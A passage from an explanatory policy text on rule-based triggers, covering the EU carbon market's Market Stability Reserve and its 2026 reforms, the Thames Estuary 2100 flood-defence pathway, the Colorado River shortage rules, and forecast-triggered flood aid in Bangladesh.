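If a government closes coal power stations now and companies need 20 million fewer allowances this year, the surplus grows by 20 million. If the surplus is then between 833 and 1,096 million, the reserve takes in all 20 million. If the reserve is already above its limit, the EU cancels those allowances, and total emissions fall by 20 million tonnes. Grischa Perino showed in 2018 that, for this reason, early reductions could have a lasting effect under the new rules.

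In *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (2021), Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl found that reductions in demand for allowances can increase total emissions if they are announced far in advance. For example, a government might announce today that it will close power stations in 2040, reducing demand for allowances by 100 million that year.

1. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper in 2040.
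2. Saving allowances for later becomes less attractive, so companies sell or use more of them now, and today's price falls.
3. Because emitting is cheaper, companies emit, say, 20 million tonnes more over the next few years.
4. The surplus is 20 million smaller, so the reserve takes 20 million fewer allowances and the EU cancels 20 million fewer.
5. In 2040 the power stations close, but by then the surplus is too small for the reserve to take anything. Other companies use the 100 million allowances.

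A policy meant to reduce emissions raises the total by 20 million tonnes, even though nobody has cheated or misreported anything. This is a form of Goodhart's law, since the surplus becomes a less reliable measure of excess supply for the EU once companies adjust it to what they expect. Unlike in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a more credible announcement makes the problem worse.

The size of the effect in practice is less certain. It requires companies to plan ten or more years ahead. If most look only a few years ahead, an announcement about 2040 will hardly change today's price. The effect also applies only to reductions made after the reserve stops taking allowances, whereas the same formula makes early reductions more effective. So the finding is a reason for governments to close power stations sooner, but not necessarily to abolish the reserve.

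As a direct remedy, EU law also lets a country that closes a power station cancel the allowances it no longer needs, but few have done so. Voluntary cancellations up to the end of 2025 totalled 0.7 million allowances, while the EU cancelled 270.5 million from the reserve on 1 January 2025 alone.

### The changes of 2026

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances and keep them in the reserve as a buffer. EU leaders had complained in March about high and volatile energy prices. Parliament and the member governments both preferred to keep some cancellation but disagreed about how much.

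| | Proposed limit on the reserve |
|---|---|
| Commission, April | None |
| Council, September | None until the end of 2030, then 800 million |
| Parliament, September | 650 million from February 2027 |
| Agreement, 20 October | 700 million as soon as the law takes effect |

Parliament approved the agreement on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reported that the Council still had to adopt it formally and that it would take effect three days after publication.

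The date matters because the EU cancels allowances each January. The reserve held 400 million on 1 January 2026. The Commission's figures imply that it will gain about 184 million by the end of August and another 63 million by the end of December, bringing it to about 647 million. Under the old limit, the EU would cancel about 247 million allowances in January 2027. If the new limit applies by then, the EU will cancel none.

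By the end of August 2027, however, the reserve should hold about 774 million allowances, so cancellation would probably resume the following January. From then on, each additional allowance in the reserve would again lead to one more being cancelled. The agreement therefore saves up to 300 million allowances but doesn't fix the problem Gerlagh and his co-authors identified. The Commission's original proposal would have largely removed that problem, because every allowance in the reserve could eventually return to the market. It would also have removed the extra benefit of closing a power station early.

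In July 2026 the Commission proposed a larger change, which would halve the share that goes into the reserve from 24 to 12 percent. Mondaq's *EU-kommissionen föreslår en ny inriktning för EU:s utsläppshandel efter 2030* says that this would apply from 2028 and that the thresholds would then fall gradually. At the surplus recorded for 2024, the reserve would have taken 138 million allowances instead of 275.5 million. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the cut because the market will be smaller after 2030. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, warned of "chronic oversupply" in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026).

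Thresholds set as fixed numbers do become outdated when the market shrinks, and lowering them on a schedule is sensible. That argument is weaker for the lower percentage, since 24 percent of a small surplus is already a small number. The Commission also proposed to reduce the emissions cap more slowly from 2031 and to give industry free allowances for longer, so the cost to companies was probably part of the reason for the changes. Negotiations were expected to take about a year, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026).

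The EU has handled these changes differently from how the US Congress handled PAYGO. While Parliament considered the Commission's proposal to weaken the cancellation rule, the Commission still used the existing formula to calculate the next 12 months' reduction in auctions. Companies could follow the public negotiations for months before anything changed. But they have reason to expect more changes, which makes the formula less useful for planning.

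### Reacting to emissions or to a market quantity

The Swiss levy depends on emissions, which the policy is meant to reduce. Anticipation helps the policy because if homeowners expect a higher levy and install heat pumps early, emissions fall, and the levy may not need to rise. A single household can't prevent an increase by using less oil, but it avoids paying the levy on the oil it no longer burns.

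The Market Stability Reserve withholds allowances when the number in circulation is high, whatever the reason. A recession may have left factories idle, or subsidies for wind power may have reduced the need for coal. In either case there are probably too many allowances, and withholding some makes sense. But companies may instead be saving allowances because they expect a shortage, and withholding more would then make that shortage worse.

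This indicator suited the EU's problem in the 2010s, which was a surplus of permits. The cap already limited total emissions, so a rule that reacted only to emissions above the cap would not have reduced the surplus.

A separate EU carbon market for buildings and road transport, known as ETS2, will also use price as an indicator. The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport* describes a deal under which the EU could release 40 million extra allowances, instead of 20 million, when the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 prices. A price trigger can respond much sooner than one based on a surplus that officials publish once a year, and it uses a price that drivers and tenants will notice. But a temporary spike can set it off just as the lasting rise that a tighter cap is supposed to cause can. The deal also makes the release of allowances more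 gradual when fewer than 260 million are in circulation, to avoid a jump at the threshold. ETS2 should start in 2028, and on 23 November 2026 eight governments asked the Commission not to delay it again.

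## The Thames Estuary flood plan and its decision points

A flood barrier across a river may take 30 years to build, and a government can't adjust its height afterwards the way it can raise or lower a carbon levy by a few francs. Engineers must choose the height without knowing how far the sea will rise during the barrier's life.

Estimates of sea level rise by 2100 differ widely. A study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). The highest scenario in the UK's official 2018 projections gives 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100 at Southend, in the outer Thames Estuary. London may spend billions too early if it builds for the higher figure now, but it may have to start again if it builds for the lower one.

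About 1.4 million people live behind the estuary's defences, which include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. The Thames Barrier at Woolwich, in east London, has gates that close against exceptionally high tides. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for upgrading these defences in stages. For each stage, the plan sets a required height and a deadline that the agency can move as the evidence changes.

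### Tipping points, signposts and triggers

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out the general method a year later in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. An adaptation tipping point is the condition in which a measure no longer meets its objective. For a flood wall, this might be a particular sea level. Planners use projections to estimate when the sea will reach that level, so a faster rise brings the date forward but leaves the level unchanged.

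A signpost, or indicator, is what planners monitor to see whether a tipping point is getting closer. A trigger is the signpost value at which they must start on the next measure. It has to leave enough time for construction, as in the lead-time formula for the town's water treatment plant. A pathway is a sequence of measures in which each is ready before the previous one reaches its tipping point.

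On the Thames, each defence's tipping point depends on what the defence does. The walls downstream of the Barrier must hold back storm tides, which occur when a storm in the North Sea coincides with a high tide. The Barrier protects central London from a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year. These defences reach their tipping points when the sea is too high for them to give the required protection.

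The walls upstream only have to hold back ordinary high tides, because the Barrier keeps out the storm tides. When the agency forecasts that a tide will come over these walls, it closes the Barrier. As the sea rises, it will have to close the Barrier more often, leaving less time for maintenance and making the Barrier less reliable. The agency has therefore limited closures to an average of 50 a year. The upstream walls reach their tipping point when they are too low to keep closures within that limit, even if no water has ever come over them.

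### One pathway to 2120

The heights and current deadlines below come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The heights apply to only some of the walls and vary by location.

| Step | Extra height | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls | 30–60 cm | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose an upgrade or replacement for the Barrier | – | 2050 | 2040 |
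| Raise upstream walls | About 50 cm | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working, and raise downstream walls again | 100–150 cm more | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | 50 cm more | 2100 | 2090 |

One of the seven options for the Barrier is to build a new one at Long Reach, near Dartford. The agency expects the present Barrier to stop giving the required protection against storm tides in 2070, so the new one would have to be working by then. Design and construction take many years, so the government would have to choose this option by 2040 and the land would have to be available by 2050. Until the government chooses, the agency needs rights to the land for every option, and it plans to work out by 2030 how to secure them.

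By about 2120, the higher upstream walls would no longer be enough, and raising them again would change the riverside too much. The agency would instead add a second set of gates to the Long Reach barrier, with locks for ships. The gates could then close for many ordinary high tides, and one set could work while engineers repaired the other. Much later, the barrier might become a permanently closed barrage.

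London could build the second gates and locks from the start, but the agency says current projections don't justify the cost. Under the pathway, the city can postpone them and choose a site where they could still be added.

### What the reviews changed

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan at least every ten.

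The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that the sea at Southend rose by about 15 centimetres between 1911 and 2018. The rise averaged 1.4 millimetres a year over the whole period, but 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The share of walls in the required condition had fallen from 98.6 to 97.5 percent in five years, slightly below the 98 percent target.

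In 2023 the agency brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward by 15 years, partly because of the faster rise in sea level. The agency had also adopted a higher projection, a higher estimate of present spring tides (the largest regular high tides) and a new way to forecast closures of the Thames Barrier. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes the forecasting model, which simulates many possible futures with different combinations of sea level, storms, tidal cycles, river flows and forecasting errors. The model showed that peaks in the tidal cycles would increase the number of closures in some years, which the earlier method had not taken into account.

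A new estimate of present storm tides was lower than the old one, which by itself would have let the agency raise the downstream walls later. The agency kept the 2040 deadline but lengthened the planning time for that work from 5 years to 10–15 years.

The agency also moved the decision on the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, although it still expected the present one to last until 2070. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, this was to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction. The time between the decision and the opening of a new barrier grew from 20 years to 30. Even if planners forecast sea levels correctly, they can set a trigger too late by underestimating how long the response takes.

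### A slow rise in noisy data

If the sea at Southend continued to rise at 3.6 millimetres a year, the total rise between 1990 and 2100 would be about 40 centimetres. Yet the 2021 review found the same rate comparable to the highest official scenario, which starts slowly and speeds up to reach 1.15 metres. The sea had risen by about 10 centimetres between 1990 and 2018, so reaching 1.15 metres would take an average rise of nearly 13 millimetres a year after that. Planners therefore can't tell from the recent rate which of these rises London should expect.

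It also takes years to measure the rate itself, because weather and tidal cycles make the average sea level vary from year to year. Suppose that these variations are independent and have a standard deviation of σ. After n years, the standard error of the measured rate is approximately

σ × √(12/n³).

If σ is 30 millimetres, the standard error is 3.3 millimetres a year after 10 years, 1.2 after 20 and 0.6 after 30. If the true rate jumped from 1.4 to 3.6 millimetres a year, the difference of 2.2 would exceed two standard errors, a common test for a real change, only after about 21 years. Detection would take longer in practice, because tidal cycles last for years and the variations are not independent.

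A city that waited 21 years for this proof and then spent 30 years building a barrier would be ready about 50 years after the change began. The agency therefore sets its deadlines from projections and uses the tide gauges to check them. This lets it act sooner, but any errors in the projections carry over into the deadlines.

The number of closures is even noisier. According to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the Barrier closed 4 times in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase, despite the higher totals in later decades. Half of the 188 closures came in three seasons, with 24 in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14. A limit of 50 in any single year would have been reached in 2014, while the average was still far below it.

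In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) proposed another kind of signal, the number of times the water reaches a given height within a set period, such as ten years. They calculated the chance that this signal would come too early or too late. In their New Zealand case, they expected the first signals to appear in ten-year periods beginning in 2021. They concluded that planners can be confident of acting before the water reaches the harmful level, but will find it hard to avoid acting too early. On the Thames, acting too early would mean paying for a barrier years before London needed it.

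### Reports that the Barrier may not last until 2070

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior Environment Agency officials thought London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), their reason is that the gates are closing more often than the agency had anticipated. The officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. They also said a replacement could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

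If they are right, the 2040 deadline is too late. Counting back 30 years from 2050–2060 gives a decision date between 2020 and 2030. A replacement begun in 2026 might not open until 2056. The cost would also exceed £16.2 billion, the Environment Agency's figure in *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* for the entire plan from 2023 to 2100, including the Barrier's replacement.

The officials' forecast is uncertain. In *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes reports more than 221 closures since 1982. Subtracting the figures for earlier decades leaves at least 33 since the start of 2020, or around five a year. Reaching an average of 50 a year by 2035 would require a very steep increase, although closures can rise quickly once ordinary high tides reach the top of the walls.

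The agency can still reduce the number of closures. Some are precautionary, made because the agency can't be sure the water will stay below the walls. These count towards the limit of 50 even when they prove unnecessary. The plan assumes that by 2040 every high-tide forecast will be within 20 centimetres of the actual level. The agency also closes the Barrier to reduce river flooding in west London, which was not the Barrier's original purpose, but it intends to stop doing this for smaller floods by 2035.

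Ivan Haigh of the University of Southampton, who helped build the closure model, had already given a similar range for the Barrier's life. In *Before the flood*, he says the Barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if it kept closing for river floods. He is fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency ended those closures, improved its forecasts and raised London's walls. Even the later dates are earlier than the plan's estimate.

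Raising the walls may be the hardest part. The agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defences, and other organisations and landowners the rest. Rosanes reports that some in the agency doubt it can get enough landowners to take part. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency do necessary work on a neglected wall and charge the owner, but farther down the estuary it has no express power to force owners to maintain their defences.

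### Postponing the decision

The plan requires a decision by 2040, but it doesn't specify what happens if nobody makes one. This is the third grade of automaticity in the road-salting example, where the manager has to decide but the lorries stay in if he doesn't. Without a decision, London would keep relying on the old Barrier. Each government has a reason to leave the choice to the next, because choosing a replacement means finding the money and facing the objections, while most of the benefit comes decades later.

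There is some evidence for this objection. Before the 2012 plan, the environment minister Phil Woolas said that ministers would need to decide on a second barrier "some time next year", according to The Independent's *Call for second Thames barrier planned*. The plan then set the deadline at 2050. But the delay had a technical justification. Although experts had feared that the Barrier might not cope after 2030, the agency later concluded that it could last until 2070. Waiting also kept options open. In 2012 the agency favoured upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but by 2023 it found that all the options were much closer in costs and benefits.

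The 2023 update is weak evidence against the objection. The agency brought deadlines forward when its estimates got worse, but the present government gives up very little by moving a decision from 2050 to 2040. Tasks due sooner are a better test. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* called for an investment strategy by 2025, including a way to finance the new barrier or upgrade. In August 2026, according to Rosanes, the agency was still exploring how to pay for it.

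Fixing the heights in advance makes it harder for a government to save money by quietly accepting a lower wall. The limit on closures is easier to change. The agency sets it, counts the closures and runs the Barrier, and raising the limit from 50 to 60 would let it delay raising the upstream walls. Engineers might have good reasons for such a change, but a government might also want it to save money. The Met Office reviewed the agency's work on sea level and river flows for the 2021 report, and a similar outside review of the closure limit would make it easier to tell whether a change was made for engineering reasons or to save money.

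The Netherlands has tried to use legislation to make postponement less likely. Its Delta Programme for flood protection and water supply has a dedicated fund and a commissioner who proposes a programme of work every year. The fund doesn't force ministers to choose a particular defence, but it avoids one of the main reasons for delay on the Thames, which is that no date is set for the funding even though there is one for the decision.

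## Water cuts on the Colorado River tied to the level of Lake Mead

The rules for sharing out water shortages on the Colorado River, in the American West, expired in 2026. The seven states that had agreed on them in 2007 could not agree on new ones, so the federal government wrote the replacement. Water managers had no existing arrangement to fall back on, whereas London keeps the old Thames Barrier if a British government misses its 2040 deadline there.

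### Who shares the river

The river supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin, where most of the water falls as snow. Arizona, California and Nevada form the Lower Basin. Water leaves the Upper Basin through Lake Powell and runs down the Grand Canyon into Lake Mead. From there the Bureau of Reclamation, part of the federal Department of the Interior, delivers it to the Lower Basin and Mexico.

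Managers measure the water in acre-feet. One acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and supplies about three households for a year. In a normal year California may use 4.4 million acre-feet, Arizona 2.8 million and Nevada 0.3 million, for a total of 7.5 million. Mexico's share under a 1944 treaty is 1.5 million.

### Why the states agreed in 2007

Each year the Secretary of the Interior declares whether the Lower Basin's supply is normal, in surplus or short. In 2005, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *2007 Interim Guidelines*, the department had criteria for the first two conditions but no detailed rules for a shortage, which no Secretary had declared. As a drought set in, storage in the river's reservoirs fell from 94 to 54 percent of capacity between October 1999 and September 2007. Phoenix and Las Vegas could see that a cut might come, but not at what lake level or how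 large.

In 2005, the states that share the Colorado River were perhaps closer to suing each other than at any time since they first divided the river in 1922, according to the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007). The deal they reached gave the Lower Basin cuts it could plan for and let its cities and farm districts store saved water in Lake Mead for later use. It also reduced the risk that the Upper Basin would have to curtail its own use to supply the states downstream. All seven states promised to negotiate before going to court. Because the lake's level would trigger the cuts, they did not have to agree on how long the drought would last.

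The federal government had also studied a stricter rule, with larger and more frequent cuts to keep more water in the reservoirs. It chose a version based largely on the states' joint proposal, partly because a rule that all seven states supported was more likely to last. The size of the cuts therefore reflected what the states would accept as well as the need to save water.

### The yearly procedure

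The rule worked in four steps.

1. In August, Reclamation ran its 24-Month Study, a projection that starts from the reservoirs' latest contents and adds forecasts of inflow and water use.
2. The study projected the level of Lake Mead on 1 January.
3. The Secretary looked up that level in the table and declared the condition for the coming year.
4. The cuts, if any, applied from January to December.

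| Projected level of Lake Mead, in feet above sea level | Arizona's cut (acre-feet) | Nevada's cut | California's cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,075 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 320,000 | 13,000 | 0 | 333,000 |
| 1,025 to just under 1,050 | 400,000 | 17,000 | 0 | 417,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 480,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

Mexico is not in the table because the two countries settle its cuts separately, under the treaty.

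The guidelines left the Secretary little choice about these cuts, but the table specified no further cuts if the lake kept falling below 1,025 feet. In that case, the Secretary would consult the states about further cuts.

Each cut lasted a full calendar year, which let cities and farmers plan but made the rule slow to react. The winter of 2025–26 brought the lowest snowpack on record. By the time anyone could measure it, Reclamation had set the 2026 deliveries from Lake Mead using a study from the previous August. The department had to act upstream instead, cutting the year's release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet and releasing up to a million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir higher in the basin.

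The right to store water in Lake Mead also affected the indicator. Suppose the lake would stand at 1,073 feet without stored water, but cities and farm districts have left enough in it to raise it to 1,077. No cut applies, even though they may later ask for most of that water back. The storage right gives people a good reason to save water, but it can make the lake look healthier than it is.

### Why the cuts were too small

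The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) concludes that the agreements themselves were not robust enough, and does not blame the reservoirs' decline on anyone breaking the rules. By August 2026, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

The small size of the cuts explains much of this. Evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead take about 1.3 million acre-feet a year, and the states' shares make no allowance for them. The largest cut in the 2007 table was 0.5 million acre-feet, less than 40 percent of those losses.

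Total storage in the river's reservoirs supports the same conclusion. It fell from 32.1 million acre-feet in September 2007 to about 20.6 million in May 2026, or roughly 0.6 million a year. To keep storage at its 2007 level, people would have had to save at least that much more water each year than they did.

The thresholds were also too low. In May 2026, Lake Mead was at about 1,056 feet and 31 percent full, while Lake Powell was 24 percent full. If an August study had projected 1,056 feet at Lake Mead for the following January, the 2007 table would have required only its smallest cut, 333,000 acre-feet. The table did not account for the water left in Lake Powell. A large release from Lake Powell could keep Lake Mead's level up while the two lakes together kept losing water.

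The cuts were also subtracted from each state's legal share, which can be more than the state uses. Nevada used 198,000 acre-feet of its 300,000 in 2025, according to KTNV's *New water year begins with cuts on horizon*. Even the largest cut for Nevada in the table, 20,000 acre-feet, would not have required Las Vegas to use less water.

The states and the federal government strengthened the rules with a set of pilot measures in 2014, a Drought Contingency Plan in 2019 and a supplement to the guidelines in 2024, but the lakes kept falling. Arizona's cuts give an idea of how much stricter the rules became. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) gives the state's new cut as 760,000 acre-feet, so the previous one must have been about 510,000, which was already more than the 480,000 in the lowest row of the 2007 table.

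### Rules written after eight dry years

The 2007 rules were a response to the worst eight years of drought in more than a century of records. That drought has now lasted 26 years. The river's average flow has continued to decline since 2007, and flows were well below average in nearly half the years from 2008 to 2025. In FOX 13 News' *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?*, Mike Schultz, the speaker of Utah's House of Representatives, points out that the river had more water when the states divided it a century ago.

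The 2007 drafters knew that droughts as severe were likely to recur and that climate change might make river flows more variable. Partly for this reason, they made the rules temporary so that managers could gain experience at low lake levels before committing to anything permanent. But the table included no way to raise the thresholds or enlarge the cuts if the river kept shrinking. Changing the numbers took another negotiation, whereas the Swiss debt brake recalculates its trend every year.

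The 2026 rules define Reclamation's "Most Probable" projection as the one that uses the median inflow, so there is an even chance that less water will arrive. By the cost-loss rule, a manager who stands to lose far more from an empty reservoir than from an unnecessary cut should act on a drier forecast. The two forecasts probably differ little when projecting a January reading in August, because most of the year's runoff arrives between April and July. They differ much more when the projection runs through the next spring.

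Reclamation has changed its procedure at Lake Powell for this reason or a similar one. When the lake is low, it now makes the final decision on the year's release in April, when it knows how much snow has fallen, instead of committing in August. It runs two official studies each month, one assuming a release of 6 million acre-feet and the other 7 million.

### The failed renegotiation

In June 2023, more than three years before the guidelines expired, the federal government began its formal review of what should replace them. Over the next two and a half years it developed options with the states, the basin's 30 tribes and others. The draft environmental review of January 2026 named no preferred option, to leave room for a deal. The negotiators missed several deadlines and then deadlocked, according to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*. The Secretary brought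 the seven governors together several times, without success. In June the Bureau of Reclamation announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states did not agree, as Myskow's *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (2026) reported. The bureau published the final review on 31 July, and the Secretary signed the decision on 21 August.

The main dispute is about who should use less water. The Upper Basin refused any mandatory cuts. Gene Shawcroft, Utah's negotiator, told FOX 13 News that his state already gets less in a dry year because there is no snow in the mountains. Most users upstream depend on that year's river flow, while the Lower Basin can draw on a reservoir. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, argues that the Upper Basin owes the states downstream a certain amount of water, and that the federal government has failed to make it deliver.

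The timing also made agreement harder than in 2007. Back then, no one had yet suffered a declared shortage, and California could support a table in which its own cut was always zero. The states also had different expectations about the future, which made it easier to reach a bargain. By 2026 the lakes were nearly empty, and every state knew that large cuts would start at once.

The options in the review differed in what they measured as well as in how much they would cut.

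| Option | What would set the Lower Basin's cuts | Largest cut, including assumed cuts to Mexico (million acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | A yearly decision by the Secretary | 0.6 |
| Basic coordination | Level of Lake Mead | 1.48 |
| Supply driven | Level of Lake Mead | 2.1 |
| Enhanced coordination | Water in Lakes Powell and Mead combined | 3.0 |
| Maximum flexibility | Water in seven reservoirs, and recent river flows | 4.0 |
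| Preferred option | New guidelines about every two years | 3.6 |

Tying cuts to the combined storage of Lake Mead and Lake Powell would have fixed a flaw in the 2007 table, because moving water from one lake to the other doesn't change the total. Under the enhanced coordination option, cuts would also have started at 1.3 million acre-feet, about the size of the yearly losses. The supply-driven option would have set releases from Lake Powell, which feed Lake Mead, at 65 percent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. Releases would then have fallen as the river became drier, without a new negotiation.

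The department adopted the preferred option, which sets limits for 2027 to 2036 but contains no formula for the cuts. For example, the three Lower Basin states can be cut by at most 3 million acre-feet a year, which is 40 percent of their normal supply. The Secretary will issue new guidelines within those limits about every two years. The states have until 1 May of the second year to make a joint proposal, which gets priority. If they don't make one, the Secretary decides.

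### The rules for 2027 and 2028

The first set of guidelines, the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), replaces the table for Lake Mead with a fixed cut of 1.25 million acre-feet in each of the two years. Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. Users in the three states would save another 700,000 acre-feet in total by the end of 2028 under voluntary agreements. Mexico agreed in September to its own two-year cuts, according to *U.S. and Mexico Reach Colorado River Deal* (Hibbert, 2026).

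The 2007 rule specified what would happen at each level of Lake Mead. The new guidelines still contain thresholds, but these only require consultation. If the lake is likely to fall below 1,010 feet within 12 months, the Secretary must consult the states and tribes about what to do. If it is likely to reach 1,125 feet, he must consult the Lower Basin about larger deliveries.

Lake Powell has a stricter rule because below 3,490 feet, the dam's power station can't run and water can leave only through outlets that engineers are reluctant to rely on for long. The guidelines aim to keep the lake at 3,510 feet by cutting releases to as little as 6 million acre-feet, or less after further consultation. The August study put Lake Powell in the lowest of three ranges, with an expected release of 6 to 7 million acre-feet, according to Maven's Notebook (2026).

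That protects Lake Powell but leaves less water in Lake Mead. The calculation below compares, in millions of acre-feet, releases from Lake Powell with the water the states and Mexico would take plus yearly losses.

| | Average release of 2008–2026, no cut | Same release, largest 2007 cut | 2027 rules, release of 7 | 2027 rules, release of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Lake Powell | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
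| Lower Basin states | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Mexico, before any cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Losses | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **Gap** | **1.8** | **1.3** | **2.05** | **3.05** |

Lake Mead won't fall by the whole gap, because tributaries below Lake Powell fill part of it, Mexico will take less than its full share, and some users will leave more water in the lake than required. But the gap is wider than before, even though the new cut is two and a half times the largest one in the 2007 table. A cut that would have roughly covered the losses in earlier years may no longer be enough to stop the lake from falling.

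### Who in California will give up the water

The three Lower Basin states can agree on how to divide the 1.25 million acre-feet in cuts. If they don't, the Secretary will divide the same total according to existing law, which would put most of it on Arizona. Like sequestration in the US budget, this default is meant to be worse than a compromise for at least some of the negotiators. It has pushed Arizona to negotiate, but it puts much less pressure on California, especially on the Imperial Irrigation District, a farming district that has a strong legal claim to the river and uses more of its water than anyone else.

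California's agencies have not agreed on who will save the 440,000 acre-feet. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies about 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, had hoped that farms would save half. One of its managers told KJZZ that Metropolitan might now have to save nearly all of it (*This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks*, 2026). Metropolitan offered to pay farm districts to save water, but they had not accepted. The Imperial Irrigation District pointed to its own programme, which could save about 160,000 acre-feet in 2026 with or without a deal.

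Federal money has helped settle such disputes in the past, but there is now less of it. KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026) describes a report comparing the administration's first 18 months with the previous 18. Funding from five major programmes for saving water in the basin fell from $675 million to $200 million. Much of the reduction came from cancelling existing contracts, which gives farmers who saw it happen less reason to rely on the next offer.

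The new rules are also being challenged in court. Nevada sued the federal government three days after the August decision, arguing that the government had broken environmental and administrative law, and Arizona joined the case in October. Nevada can easily absorb the negotiated cut of 50,000 acre-feet, but it fears a federal cut of 210,000 acre-feet, which would leave it with less than half of the water it used in 2025.

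In late November the three states sent the federal government a draft that still included California's full 440,000 acre-feet. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reported on 2 December that Imperial was not part of the draft, that Metropolitan's board had not approved a cut of that size, and that Arizona's legislature still had to vote. The new deliveries begin on 1 January 2027, but Arizona's chief negotiator, Tom Buschatzke, thought the states might be able to finish the details after that date if everyone had accepted the idea by then.

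## Disaster aid released by a forecast

The Colorado River states were still dividing up their water cuts a month before the cuts were due. Relief agencies often start even later, after the flood. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that cash then often takes two or three months to arrive, because agencies have to find money and check which households qualify.

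Anticipatory action means making these decisions before the flood. It combines a forecast trigger, a written list of what each organisation will do, and money set aside to pay for it. The Red Cross and Red Crescent call their version an early action protocol. In June 2020 the Bangladesh Red Crescent activated one for floods on the Jamuna River, with a budget of 234,803 Swiss francs to help 3,300 people. Its first stage required a forecast showing at least a 50 percent chance that the river would reach a flow expected once in ten years and stay above it for three days.

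A few days later the United Nations tried the method on the same river with much more money from its Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). The fund pays for urgent relief worldwide.

### Bangladesh in July 2020

The UN plan had two triggers, both based on forecasts for a gauge at Bahadurabad. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* describes the first, the readiness trigger. It required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance that the flow would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, which happens about once in five years. The second, the activation trigger, required a forecast, five days ahead, that the water would reach 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

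The readiness forecast came from the Global Flood Awareness System, a European model. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, no other openly available model could predict ten days ahead that the flow would stay high for three days. The activation forecast came from Bangladesh's own flood warning centre. The two models could disagree. If only the readiness trigger is met, agencies prepare unnecessarily, and if only the activation trigger is met, they have to pay people before they are ready. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN unit, therefore tested both models on past floods, and the agencies revised the thresholds so that the same floods would set off both stages.

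The timeline below draws on the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* and on an evaluation by Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25–26 June | UN agency heads in Bangladesh endorse the plan, and the UN's emergency relief chief approves it in advance |
| 4 July | The forecast meets the readiness trigger, and CERF releases money automatically |
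| 4–11 July | The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, phones households to check their details |
| 11 July | The forecast meets the activation trigger |
| 14 July | WFP pays more than half of the households |
| 15, 16 and 18 July | WFP pays more households |
| 17 July | Forecast date of the flood peak at the gauge |
| 22 July | Most common date of the local peak among surveyed households |
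| 30 July | WFP makes its last payments |

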